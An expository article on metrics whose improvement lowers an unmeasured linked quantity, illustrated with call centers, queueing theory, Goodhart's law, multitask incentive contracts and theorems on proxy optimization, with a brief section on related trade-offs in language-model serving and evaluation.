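# When improving a reported metric lowers a linked quantity that nobody measures

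## What it means for a metric to have a hidden cost

A metric has a hidden cost when raising it lowers something else that people care about and that nobody measures. This can happen when two desirable things depend on the same limited resource, such as staff time, or the same decision threshold, such as the score above which a filter blocks a message. Researchers in economics, operations management and artificial intelligence have written about this problem, often under the name of Goodhart's law, a saying about targets that covers several different failures and fits this one only loosely.

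### A call center that counts calls

Suppose a call center publishes how many calls each agent handles per hour and pays bonuses on it, but doesn't record whether agents solve the callers' problems. Calls per hour is the *reported metric*, the number that people publish, reward or optimize. The share of calls in which the agent solves the problem is the *coupled quantity*, something else people care about that may fall when the metric rises because the two are linked (here, by the agent's time). The figures below are illustrative, and the last column multiplies the two before it.

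| Operating point | How agents work | Calls handled per hour | Share of calls solved | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old software, slow record searches | 6 | 84% | 5.0 |
| B | New software, unhurried | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| C | New software, brisk | 10 | 84% | 8.4 |
| D | New software, hurried | 12 | 70% | 8.4 |
| E | New software, very hurried | 14 | 50% | 7.0 |

Each row is an *operating point*, a combination of the two quantities at which the center could run. The only cost of moving from A to B is the price of the software. Agents stop hunting for records, handle two more calls an hour and solve more of them. Point A therefore has *slack*, which is room to improve one quantity without worsening the other. Points B to E have no slack. They lie on the *trade-off frontier*, the set of best achievable combinations, where one quantity can improve only if the other gets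 worse. The frontier depends on the staff and their tools, so better tools or training can push it outward and create slack again.

The *exchange rate* is the amount of the coupled quantity lost for one more unit of the reported metric at a given point. It can vary along the frontier. Each extra call per hour lowers the share of calls solved by 3 percentage points between B and C, 7 between C and D, and 10 between D and E. A manager who estimated the rate from the first step would badly underestimate it on the last. The center moves along the frontier under *optimization pressure*, which is how hard people, selection or training push the reported metric. Posting the number on a noticeboard exerts little pressure, a bonus exerts more, and firing the slowest tenth of the agents every quarter exerts a great deal.

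Point E is also worse than it looks, because repeat calls count toward the reported metric the same way first calls do. If every caller with an unsolved problem calls again, half of the calls at E are repeats, compared with one in ten at B.

Frontiers on which each further gain in the reported metric means a much larger loss in the linked quantity turn up in more realistic settings too. In *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers*, Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues (2012) used a year of records from a financial firm, about 2.7 million calls, to simulate different rules for assigning calls to agents. They compared the rules on average waiting time and the share of calls solved, at a *utilization* (the share of a server's capacity in use, written ρ) of about 90%. A rule that favored the fastest agent for each type of call gave an average wait of 0.098 minutes and solved 85.3%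 of calls. A rule that multiplied each agent's speed by the chance of solving the call cut the wait to 0.060 minutes and solved 86.6%, because callers whose problems aren't solved ring back and lengthen the queue. A center using the first rule could therefore improve both measures at once, but even a manager who cared only about waiting would have needed data on solved problems to find the better rule.

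Later gains in the share solved lengthened the average wait. Raising the share from 88.6% to 90.0% added about 15 seconds, or roughly ten seconds per percentage point. The last 0.6 points raised the wait from half a minute to more than seven minutes, or nearly eleven minutes per point.

### Three conditions that must hold together

A rise in a call center's calls per hour has a hidden cost only if calls per hour is structurally linked to another quantity, the center has no slack left, and calls per hour is the only one of the two that anyone measures.

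A *structural trade-off* results from how a system works, for example because of a shared resource or threshold, and not merely from a correlation in past data. In *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan describe one that applies to call centers. In many services, customers get more value when the provider spends more time with them, but longer service makes other customers wait longer.

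Past data can hide such a link. In the records that Mehrotra and colleagues used, speed and solving had a correlation of +0.41, probably because easy calls are both quicker and more likely to end well, and experienced agents tend to be better on both counts. A manager can't infer from this what will happen when an agent who now takes six minutes must finish in four. The team also simulated call centers in which speed and solving were perfectly correlated, uncorrelated or perfectly opposed. The tradeoff curve between waiting and solving kept its general shape in every case, because solving the most problems still meant holding callers in a queue for the agent best suited to them.

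Without a link, the share solved in the table would be 90% from B to E, and 14 calls an hour would mean 12.6 solved problems. A phone line that only reads out account balances might come close to this. *Does haste always make waste?* (2018) proposes a class of services in which prompt response is the main driver of quality, so quantity and quality should rise together. *Is the quantity-quality trade-off in call centres a false dichotomy?* (2014) draws on an in-depth field study of a large call center to argue that the two do not necessarily trade off. However, it is hard to tell from field observation whether a center has no link or still has slack, and the difference matters as soon as the pressure grows.

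The early months of a drive for speed are reassuring because the center has slack. Everything improves from A to B, and at C the center solves more problems per hour than ever. Over that stretch, calls per hour is an excellent guide to problems solved. Past D, problems solved per hour falls as calls per hour rises. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives this reversal in a general model with a shared resource constraint.

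Now suppose the managers have the whole table on the wall. Moving from C to D still lowers the share of calls that solve the problem by 14 percentage points, but the managers can see this drop and that the two extra calls an hour produce no extra solved problems. They may reject the move, or accept it knowingly because the queue is too long. If only the calls column is on the wall, moving from C to E looks like a 40% gain in productivity, even though the number of problems solved per hour drops by a sixth.

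V. F. Ridgway described a close real parallel in a 1956 article on the side effects of performance measurement. According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, a public employment service judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and placed very few applicants. Such a loss does not always reverse when the pressure lifts. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) modeled a consumer lending center at a major British bank, calibrating the model with interviews, observation and archival data. Temporary surges in demand permanently eroded service standards, and the center's own aspirations for quality were part of the mechanism.

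### How this differs from other misleading targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people use it to control something. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase, which *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Both statements are called *Goodhart's law*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), all of which concern a proxy that stops tracking a goal. The call center's trouble can arise even when the metric is accurate and worth improving. Agents at E do handle fourteen calls an hour, and callers like short queues, but something else gets worse.

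Regressional failure occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Choosing the agent with the highest call count last month selects partly for speed and partly for a run of easy calls. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random error. If luck and real differences vary by the same amount and both follow a normal distribution, an agent who measures four calls above average is really about two above it. That is less than the count suggested, but the agent is still a better choice than one picked at random, and nobody has lost anything. The result can be worse when huge errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A new month of data will usually reveal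 luck, but a hidden cost recurs every month.

In extremal failure, optimization pushes the proxy outside its usual range, where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its readings no longer predict damage as they did. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary noise. Running out of slack is a change of this kind, so the categories overlap here. A manager who uses calls per hour as a proxy for problems solved meets an extremal failure beyond D. The remedies differ because better data can repair a proxy that fails outside its usual range but can't supply the missing minutes.

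Causal failure happens when people improve a proxy that does not produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example involving *language models*, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which people use to answer questions and write code. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. If developers then select for a score that has come to reward length, they get longer answers that are no better. This wastes effort but need not harm the goal, whereas at point E the extra speed itself leaves problems unsolved.

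The remaining kind is adversarial, which includes deliberate gaming. An agent who hangs up after five seconds still gets credit for handling a call. In another of Ridgway's cases, law enforcement investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked quick, easy ones as the deadline approached, while more urgent and difficult cases waited. Audits can catch some of this, but they would find nothing at point D, where conscientious agents are doing what the bonus rewards and running out of time. Manheim separately describes a problem that fits point D better, in which the goals themselves conflict and there may be no single metric that fits them all.

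### The same problem in AI systems

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that these effects matter more as optimization becomes more powerful, and they single out AI for that reason. Several of the metrics people use to judge language models are also linked to other quantities.

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. A company that serves a model to many users can report total tokens per second, but the users share the machine's capacity, so the total may rise while each user waits longer. *Goodput*, a stricter measure, is the rate of completed requests that meet stated delay limits.

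After a model's initial training on text, developers train it further to follow instructions and behave as they intend. This *post-training* also affects when the model declines a request (a *refusal*). The model can err by refusing a harmless request (*over-refusal*) or by giving harmful help in answer to a harmful one (*harmful compliance*). If a model refuses whatever looks more dangerous than some threshold, moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, the model has to get better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

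A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. If the rule rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. *Abstention*, answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, never earns a point, so a model can rank higher by guessing more while giving its users more wrong answers.

### Questions to ask of an improved number

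The order matters, because a bad answer early on can make the later questions pointless.

1. Is the gain real? Measure again on fresh cases, and check what now counts as a success. Five-second calls should not.
2. What changed in the system to produce the gain, and which resource or threshold did the change draw on?
3. What else depends on that resource or threshold? The people who would bear the loss, here the callers, often know before the managers do.
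4. Did anyone measure that coupled quantity before and after the change, under the same conditions? If not, nobody yet knows whether the system as a whole got better.
5. Did the coupled quantity fall? If it held steady or rose, the gain probably came from slack, and it is worth finding out how much is left.
6. If it fell, what was the exchange rate, and would the people who pay it agree to the trade?
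7. How much harder will the pressure push from here? In the call center, the third step along the frontier cost more than three times as much per call as the first.

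## A worked case: what a busier queue costs

Anyone who runs a call center, a hospital or a computer system has to choose between finishing more work and finishing each piece sooner. For a simple queue, mathematicians can calculate the whole trade-off frontier. The reported metric is *throughput*, the number of jobs completed per hour, or utilization, which rises with throughput if the server's speed stays the same. The coupled quantity is delay, which engineers often call *latency*. It is the time a job spends waiting and being worked on.

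### Little's law and the single-server queue

Suppose one clerk processes insurance claims, which arrive at an average of λ per hour (the *arrival rate*). While working, the clerk finishes an average of μ claims per hour (the *service rate*), so each claim takes 1/μ hours of work on average. Utilization is ρ = λ/μ. A clerk who can finish 12 claims an hour and receives 9 is busy 75% of the time. As long as ρ stays below 1, the clerk eventually finishes everything that arrives, and throughput equals the arrival rate.

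*Little's law* links the arrival rate to the average number of jobs in the system, L, and the average time a job spends there, W:

L = λW

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) describes a student who receives 50 emails a day that need a reply and has 150 waiting on average. The average reply therefore takes three days, which the student can work out without timing any messages. The law holds for any number of servers, any order of service and any mix of short and long jobs.

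The proof starts with the total hours that jobs spend in the system during a day. Dividing that total by the length of the day gives the average number of jobs present (L), and dividing it by the number of jobs gives the average time per job (W). *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives the physical reason, which is that an item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. The law doesn't specify how delay responds to load. If 10% more claims arrive, L might rise by 10% while W stays the same, or both might rise sharply.

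To find out which, we need a model of the randomness. In the simplest one, claims arrive at random, independently of each other and of the queue's length. Job lengths follow an *exponential distribution*, so many jobs are short, a few are long, and a claim the clerk has already started needs as much more time, on average, as a new one. The clerk handles claims in order of arrival, and nobody gives up waiting.

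A new claim then finds L others ahead of it on average. Each of them needs 1/μ hours, and so does the new claim, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Replacing L with λW gives W = ρW + 1/μ, and therefore

W = (1/μ) / (1 − ρ)

The last column of the table shows how much an increase in load adds to the delay, for a clerk who averages five minutes per claim.

| Utilization ρ | Time in the system, in average service times | Time with five-minute claims | Rise in time for each 1% rise in load |
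|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 10 minutes | 1% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 25 minutes | 4% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50 minutes | 9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 99% |

Raising utilization from 95% to 99% increases throughput by 4% and multiplies the average time a job spends in the system by five. Going from 80% to 90% adds five jobs to the average number in the system, while going from 0 to 80% adds four. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) points out that managers tend to think of 90% busy as only a little worse than 80%.

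Differentiating the formula for W gives a slope of W/(1 − ρ), so a 1% rise in ρ raises W by about ρ/(1 − ρ) percent. In this model ρ/(1 − ρ) is also the average number of jobs in the system, so a manager can estimate the exchange rate from the average number of claims at the desk. If that average is nine, 1% more work makes the average claim take about 9% longer. The rule works for small increases in ρ and understates the effect of large ones. A 1% rise from 0.95 increases W by 23%, and a 1% rise from 0.99 takes ρ to 0.9999 and W to 10,000 service times.

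This queue never has slack in the sense of the call center's point A, because every extra claim lengthens the average time. But at low utilization the increase is so small that it looks like slack. Doubling utilization from 10% to 20% raises the average time from 1.11 to 1.25 service times, a change few people would notice in a month of data.

### Accepting exactly as much work as one can do

At ρ = 1 the formula divides by zero, which seems odd because the clerk is taking on no more work than they can do. *Throughput vs. Latency* (2024), a dialogue between LessWrong forum members alkjash and Ruby, uses a model of an inbox to explain what happens. The model leaves out the moments when nothing changes. At each remaining step, the inbox grows by one task with probability p or shrinks by one with probability 1 − p, except that it can't fall below zero. When p is one half, work comes in exactly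 as fast as the worker can do it.

Without the floor at zero, the inbox would follow a random walk that is as likely to go up as down. After t steps, the walk is typically about √t from its start, but its average position is still zero. With the floor, a run of quick tasks leaves the worker idle, and that idle time can't be saved for later, while a run of slow tasks still adds to the backlog. Each idle step leaves the inbox one task higher than the unrestricted walk would be. The number of idle steps equals the depth of the walk's lowest point so far, which also grows roughly as √t. The expected backlog therefore grows without limit, roughly as the square root of time, so it doubles over a period four times as long.

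Even so, a worker at p = 1/2 will keep clearing the inbox, at longer and longer intervals. An occasional empty inbox is therefore poor evidence that the load is sustainable.

Short trials mislead for a related reason. When a server is busy almost all the time, a queue that starts empty grows for a long time before it settles at its long-run average. For the clerk, the standard measure of this settling time is about 380 service times at ρ = 0.9, or a day and a half of continuous work. At ρ = 0.99, it is about 40,000 service times, or more than four months of continuous work. A manager who tried 99% utilization for two weeks would see delays well below the long-run average and might reasonably conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

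### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

Real arrivals and jobs can be more regular than the simple model assumes, or much less. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that allows for both. Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a set of lecture notes from the Israeli university, gives it in this form:

average wait ≈ (1/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2

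The wait here excludes the time spent on the job. The first factor is the average service time. The second is the effect of utilization, which is 1 when the server is busy half the time and 99 at ρ = 0.99. The third measures variability, using the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between arrivals (cₐ) and of the service times (cₛ). Both coefficients are 1 in the clerk's case, so the third factor equals 1, and adding the service time gives the earlier formula. If jobs arrived on an exact timetable and all took the same time, both coefficients would be zero and nobody would wait at any utilization below 1.

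The approximation is exact when arrivals are random, and it generally becomes more accurate as ρ approaches 1. Because the factors multiply, reducing variability saves the most time in a busy system. If every claim took exactly five minutes but claims still arrived at random, the average wait would fall by half, saving two and a half minutes at ρ = 0.5 and more than 22 minutes at ρ = 0.9.

Sending the clerk more claims changes only ρ and moves the office along its frontier. Extra capacity, pooled servers or steadier work move the frontier itself, and an office can take the gain as shorter delays, more throughput or some of each. In *Latency Sneaks Up On You*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how easily people misread this. Teams there that make their software more efficient often see delays fall sharply and then creep back up because the load or the number of servers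 has changed, even though the code hasn't become any slower.

When the clerk can process 12 claims an hour and 10.8 arrive, a claim takes 50 minutes. Software that raises capacity by 10%, to 13.2, cuts that to 25 minutes. If the office then sends the clerk another 1.2 claims an hour, the time goes back to 50 minutes. Brooker says that people are often disappointed at this stage and sometimes invest too little in efficiency as a result. But the office has used the whole improvement to raise its throughput from 10.8 claims an hour to 12, a load that would have made the backlog grow forever at the old capacity.

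Pooling can reduce the time per claim at the same utilization without anyone working faster. When two clerks have separate lines at ρ = 0.9, a claim takes 50 minutes on average. If they share one line, the average falls to about 26 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. The effect grows with the number of clerks, and *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) examines how large systems can combine high utilization with good service. With a hundred clerks on one line at ρ = 0.95, the average wait is about 30 seconds, compared with 95 minutes for a single clerk. This presumably explains much of why the call centers simulated by Mehrotra and colleagues could run at about 90% utilization with average waits of a few seconds.

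So the advice in *Queue Nonlinearity* never to aim for utilization above 80–85% when delay matters is sound for one server but far too cautious for a hundred. With pooled servers, waits still climb steeply, but only at higher utilization. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1−ρ) scaling* (2017) extends to several servers the kind of bound Kingman proved for one. When the hundred clerks' utilization rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the average wait grows nearly ninefold, to more than four minutes.

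Shortening the average task can even lengthen the wait if it also makes task times less predictable. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) describe a case in which people review drafts written by an AI system. A task done by hand takes an hour and varies little (cₛ² = 0.10). With AI help, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes hours of extra work. The average time falls to 0.85 hours, but the variability rises (cₛ² = 1.25). When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, they wait longer with AI help than without it.

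At 0.5 tasks an hour, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI help. With the work itself included, the total is about 93 minutes either way, so the longer wait cancels the whole 15% gain in task speed. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team is close to overload, and AI help cuts the wait from about five hours to three. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured in a workplace, but they show why you can't tell from faster average task times whether customers get their answers sooner. Bartolucci and Vivo mention that researchers now apply the same kind of model to the computers that serve language models, where grouping requests into batches further complicates the link between throughput and delay.

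### Why throughput gets the reward

In *Throughput vs. Latency*, alkjash argues that most fields reward individuals for throughput. An academic's record shows how many papers they published over some years, but little about how long each one took. It is therefore sensible for academics to take on more projects than they can comfortably handle, so a field can produce many papers while being surprisingly slow to finish any particular one. Programmers and salespeople face similar incentives.

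Ruby adds a psychological reason. How much a person gets done feels real and obviously important, whereas someone has to point out delay. An employer who sees someone with nothing to do will find it hard to believe that this is better than giving them another task.

The dialogue's evidence that organizations suffer from this is anecdotal, and alkjash wavers on it. At first, alkjash guesses that many organizations fail because they are too heavily loaded. Later, alkjash expects most to end up on the right side of the trade-off, since finishing ten projects by the end of the year is probably better than finishing five that took a month each. Both could be true of different organizations. The model predicts how much delay high utilization causes, but whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay does.

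Ruby's main objection is that nobody needs to be idle. Ruby works at Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, where there is always another worthwhile task. Ruby asks why a worker shouldn't do the most important task available and drop it when something more important comes along. Urgent work would then be handled quickly, and the worker would always be busy.

Suppose urgent claims alone would keep the clerk busy 60% of the time, ordinary claims another 35%, and the clerk can interrupt an ordinary claim without losing time. By the clerk's formula, urgent claims then take 2.5 service times on average, as if there were no ordinary claims, while ordinary claims take 50. The average over all claims is still 20 service times, the same as without the priority rule at ρ = 0.95, so the rule has moved the delay onto ordinary claims without reducing the total.

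That may be a very good trade if urgent work stays well below capacity. alkjash doubts that it will, because people whose employers reward them for urgent tasks will take on as many as they can get. If urgent claims filled 95% of the clerk's time, even those claims would take 20 service times. Ruby recognized this problem at Lightcone, where too many tasks ended up in roughly the same top category. Finer rankings would help, but tasks of similar importance aren't worth switching between, and people are often unsure which of two tasks matters more. alkjash suspects that in a larger organization, priority labels can also turn into a signaling game.

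By the end Ruby had changed position and suggested filling about 60% of a person's time with top-priority work and the rest with tasks the person would clearly drop. *Waiting time, load factor, and queueing theory* describes a similar personal rule from a blogger at a mortgage startup: delegate or automate urgent work until it takes up less than half the time. alkjash notes that firefighters and standing armies already work this way, using quiet hours for training or maintenance.

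Whoever sets the order of a queue decides who waits longer, and a target can distort that choice. England's National Health Service has an 18-week target for planned hospital treatment. The research institute the Institute for Fiscal Studies says in *The NHS may have to prioritise the less sick* (2025) that meeting the target would require more treatment, less demand and changes in which patients go first. As the title indicates, those changes may favor less sick patients.

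### How averages hide the delay

Even an organization that measures delay can report a number that leaves out most of it. In the single-clerk model, the time in the system follows an exponential distribution, so half of all claims take less than 0.69 times the average, while one in a hundred takes more than 4.6 times. Kingman (1962), in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, proved that under fairly general conditions the distribution of waiting times in other queues also approaches an exponential one as ρ nears 1.

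Suppose the office promises to settle claims within ten service times, or 50 minutes. The average time stays within that limit up to ρ = 0.9, but at that utilization 37% of claims take longer. To settle 99% of claims within the limit, the office must keep utilization at or below 54%. Brooker considers high percentiles, such as the delay that only 1% of jobs exceed, a good early warning of overload. But they are a poor measure of whether engineers have made a system more efficient, because they change so much with load. Brooker recommends using the average for that.

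An average wait can also mislead when it is taken over days instead of customers. Near the end of *Throughput vs. Latency*, alkjash describes a sushi restaurant with no wait from Sunday to Thursday and an hour's wait on Friday and Saturday. Suppose ten times as many customers come on each busy night as on a quiet one. The owner, averaging over the seven days, gets two sevenths of an hour, or about 17 minutes. But out of every 25 customers, 20 come on a busy night and wait an hour, so the average customer waits 48 minutes.

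Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. Busy periods contain more people, so a person picked at random is more likely to have been there during one. Downey's *Relay Races and Revolving Doors* shows how large the effect can be, using undergraduate class sizes at Purdue University in 2013–14. The average class had about 35 students, but the average student's class had about 93, so the university and its students could accurately report different averages.

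The paradox also helps explain why variability lengthens queues. If buses come exactly every ten minutes, a passenger who turns up at random waits five minutes on average. If buses come at random but still average one every ten minutes, the average wait is ten minutes, because passengers are more likely to turn up during a long gap. Similarly, a claim that arrives while the clerk is busy has probably arrived during a longer-than-average job.

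Averaging utilization is just as risky. Suppose the clerk is busy 50% of the time for half of the year and 95% for the other half. Average utilization is 72.5%, for which the formula predicts a delay of 3.6 service times. But most claims arrive in the busy half, and the average claim takes almost 14. A manager who wants to know how long customers wait should record the delay of every job and average over jobs.

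### Where the simple model fails

The model assumes that everyone who joins the queue stays in it. In practice callers hang up, and the Technion notes treat a model with impatient callers as the basic one for call centers. If 110 calls an hour reach agents who can handle 100, the average wait can hold steady because at least 10 callers an hour give up. A center that reports only the waits of answered calls will look better than it is. Hospitals have a similar problem. *A compartmental modelling methodology to support strategic decision making* reviews waiting-list models, some of which count the patients who leave the list before treatment.

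Deliberately turning work away, or *load shedding*, has a similar effect on the figures. Suppose the clerk accepts claims only while fewer than ten are in the office, and claims arrive exactly as fast as the clerk can process them. The backlog no longer grows without limit, and accepted claims take an average of 5.5 service times, but the office rejects one claim in eleven. That can be the right policy. A commenter on the dialogue who has worked on large cloud systems argues that it is the only real short-term option under overload, and that an organization should therefore decide in advance whom to turn away. But rejected claims are now the coupled quantity, so the office needs to count them.

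Other systems slow the arrivals. Brooker mentions *backpressure*, in which a busy server signals its clients to send less. The queue in front of the server then stays short, though the work may be waiting somewhere else, where nobody times it.

When the clerk can tell short claims from long ones, doing the short ones first reduces the average time but delays the long ones. A few enormous jobs can dominate the variability factor and make the average wait long even at moderate utilization. Tasks also differ in how much their delay affects other people. alkjash has seen organizations in which a few indispensable people always had important work to do and everyone else spent much of the week waiting for them.

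Finally, the formula assumes a fixed service rate, but people change their pace under pressure. A team whose delays rise less than the formula predicts may have found better methods, or it may be hurrying, as the staff did in the lending center that Oliva and Sterman modeled. Bartolucci and Vivo show that cutting corners can be a rational response to a queue. Each minute a reviewer spends checking one draft delays every task behind it, so the busier the queue, the riskier a draft has to look before it is worth checking. In their example, risky drafts become more common, and the resulting congestion raises that threshold from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so reviewers stop checking drafts with a 25% chance of error.

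## Predicting when pressure on one number will do harm

For the clerk's queue, a formula gives how much delay each increase in throughput adds. Most linked quantities have no such formula, but economists and computer scientists have built general models of what happens when someone tries to improve only one of the quantities. The models predict harm under fairly specific conditions, and two large field studies, one in factories and one in hospitals, show how much those conditions matter.

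### A two-quantity example

Let m be a quantity that people measure and q one that they don't. Neither can be negative, and because both draw on the same resource, m² + q² can't exceed 100. People care about both equally, so the value of any combination is m + q. The system starts at m = 3 and q = 3, well inside the limit, and then someone raises m as high as possible.

| Stage | m | q | Value | q lost per extra unit of m at this point |
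|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Slack runs out | 9.54 | 3 | 12.54 | 3.2 |
| On the frontier | 9.80 | 2 | 11.80 | 4.9 |
| Further along | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 | 9.9 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 | no limit |

Raising m to 9.54 does not reduce q, and it lifts the value from 6 to 12.54. Raising m by the last 0.46 then eliminates all 3 units of q, and the value falls to 10.

The end is still better than the start, so a manager is right that the campaign as a whole helped, though a critic is also right that its last step went too far. The best available outcome is 14.14, with m and q both at 7.07, and neither the start nor the end reaches it.

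Whether the whole push does net harm depends on where it begins, because a system that already does well on the unmeasured quantity has more to lose. If the system starts at m = 3 and q = 8, the value is 11. Raising m to 6 doesn't lower q, and raising it further to 7.07 still increases the value. But the push ends at the same point as before (m = 10, q = 0), where the value is 10, which is now lower than at the start.

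### Why a good measure can deserve a weak bonus

The example doesn't explain why anyone would let q fall. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard explanation for human workers. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

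In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only a noisy measure of some of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured unit. The worker dislikes risk, so tying a bonus to a noisy measure requires higher average pay. The employer chooses the bonus that maximizes the value of the work minus the pay needed to compensate the worker for the effort and the risk.

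With two tasks, of which only the first is measurable, the best bonus is

bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + noise penalty)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort. The noise penalty grows with the error in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk. The important term is d, the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each added unit of measured effort. (In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation it is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost.) If measured effort is worth $10 a unit, unmeasured effort is worth $8, and d is one half, then even with a perfect measure the best bonus is only $6 a unit. If unmeasured effort were worth more than $20 a unit, the employer would do better to penalize measured output.

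When d is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the best bonus is higher than B₁ alone would justify. This might be the case for a teacher who finds it easier to teach reasoning to students who can already read.

The figures below show what the same model predicts as the second task becomes harder to measure. They use the values above, with the first task still measured perfectly, and assume a simple quadratic cost of effort.

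| Risk aversion × error variance, second task | Best bonus, first task | Best bonus, second task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect measure) | $10 | $8 |
| 1 | $8 | $4 |
| 3 | $7 | $2 |
| No measure at all | $6 | $0 |

The first task itself is the same in every row. Its bonus falls only because the employer can no longer reward the second task enough to keep the worker's attention on it.

In some jobs the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home-remodeling contractor whose client can check whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless to the client without some of that care, and that an hour of work takes the same effort whichever task it goes to. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then makes an hour spent on punctuality pay more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends no time on care.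 Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow the client's wishes. The fixed wage is the better contract even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

This extreme result depends on hours being perfectly interchangeable and on the contractor being willing to work some hours without a bonus, a willingness that earlier models had usually ignored. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in working, up to a point. Without that willingness, a fixed wage would buy no effort, and a bonus would have nothing to displace. So the most worrying cases are people who now do a lot of good work that nobody pays for or counts, such as the call-center agent who stays on the line to make sure the fix worked.

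Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with patterns in real contracts. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. The theory attributes this difference to ownership. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant bears the loss, whereas a salaried manager with a sales bonus could run it down at the company's expense. But other theories could also explain these patterns, which show how firms write contracts, not whether a bonus would have done harm.

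Twenty-five years later, in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional. He cited the bank Wells Fargo, where managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses. That case is closer to gaming than to honest effort moving from one task to another, so it supports this model less than it first appears to.

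### What happens when the optimizer never stops

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an optimizer that, unlike a contractor, doesn't get tired and has no goodwill to set its starting point. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Each attribute has a minimum value. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute always brings the world closer to that limit. A machine receives a goal, the *proxy*, that depends on only some of the attributes. Over time, it raises the proxy as close as it can to the highest achievable value.

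They prove (Theorem 1) that if this process settles at any point, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose the process settled while some omitted attribute was still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the machine could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled there.

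In the two-quantity example, lowering q from 0.5 to 0 raises m by only 0.0125. A person would probably not bother, but the machine in the theorem does, because its goal includes no penalty for doing so.

Theorem 1 does not prove that anyone ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may even be optimal, and in the example it is better than the starting state. Their Theorem 2 guarantees arbitrarily large losses, but only under two additional conditions.

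The first condition is that for any level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a *compact* set, which here means they all lie within some finite range. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The proof starts with any level of value u, however low. Because the set of states worth at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute a little more, as long as that attribute is still above its floor. The new score is higher than that of any state worth at least u, so a machine that keeps pushing the proxy toward its maximum must end up in a state worth less than u.

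The theorem's guarantee can fail without compactness. Suppose m + q can't exceed 20, q can fall without limit, and the value is m + q. The machine can trade q for m forever, but each unit of m it gains lowers q by one unit, so the value stays at 20 and nobody is worse off. The guarantee fails here because the set of states worth at least 20 is unbounded, and therefore not compact.

If the budget stays the same but the value is −2⁻ᵐ − 2⁻ᑫ, an extra unit of either quantity matters less when that quantity is plentiful and more when it is scarce. The best split is then 10 and 10, with a value of almost zero. At q = −10 the value is about −1,000, and at q = −20 it is about −1,000,000. Diminishing returns of this kind are the main part of a simpler condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove is enough for compactness.

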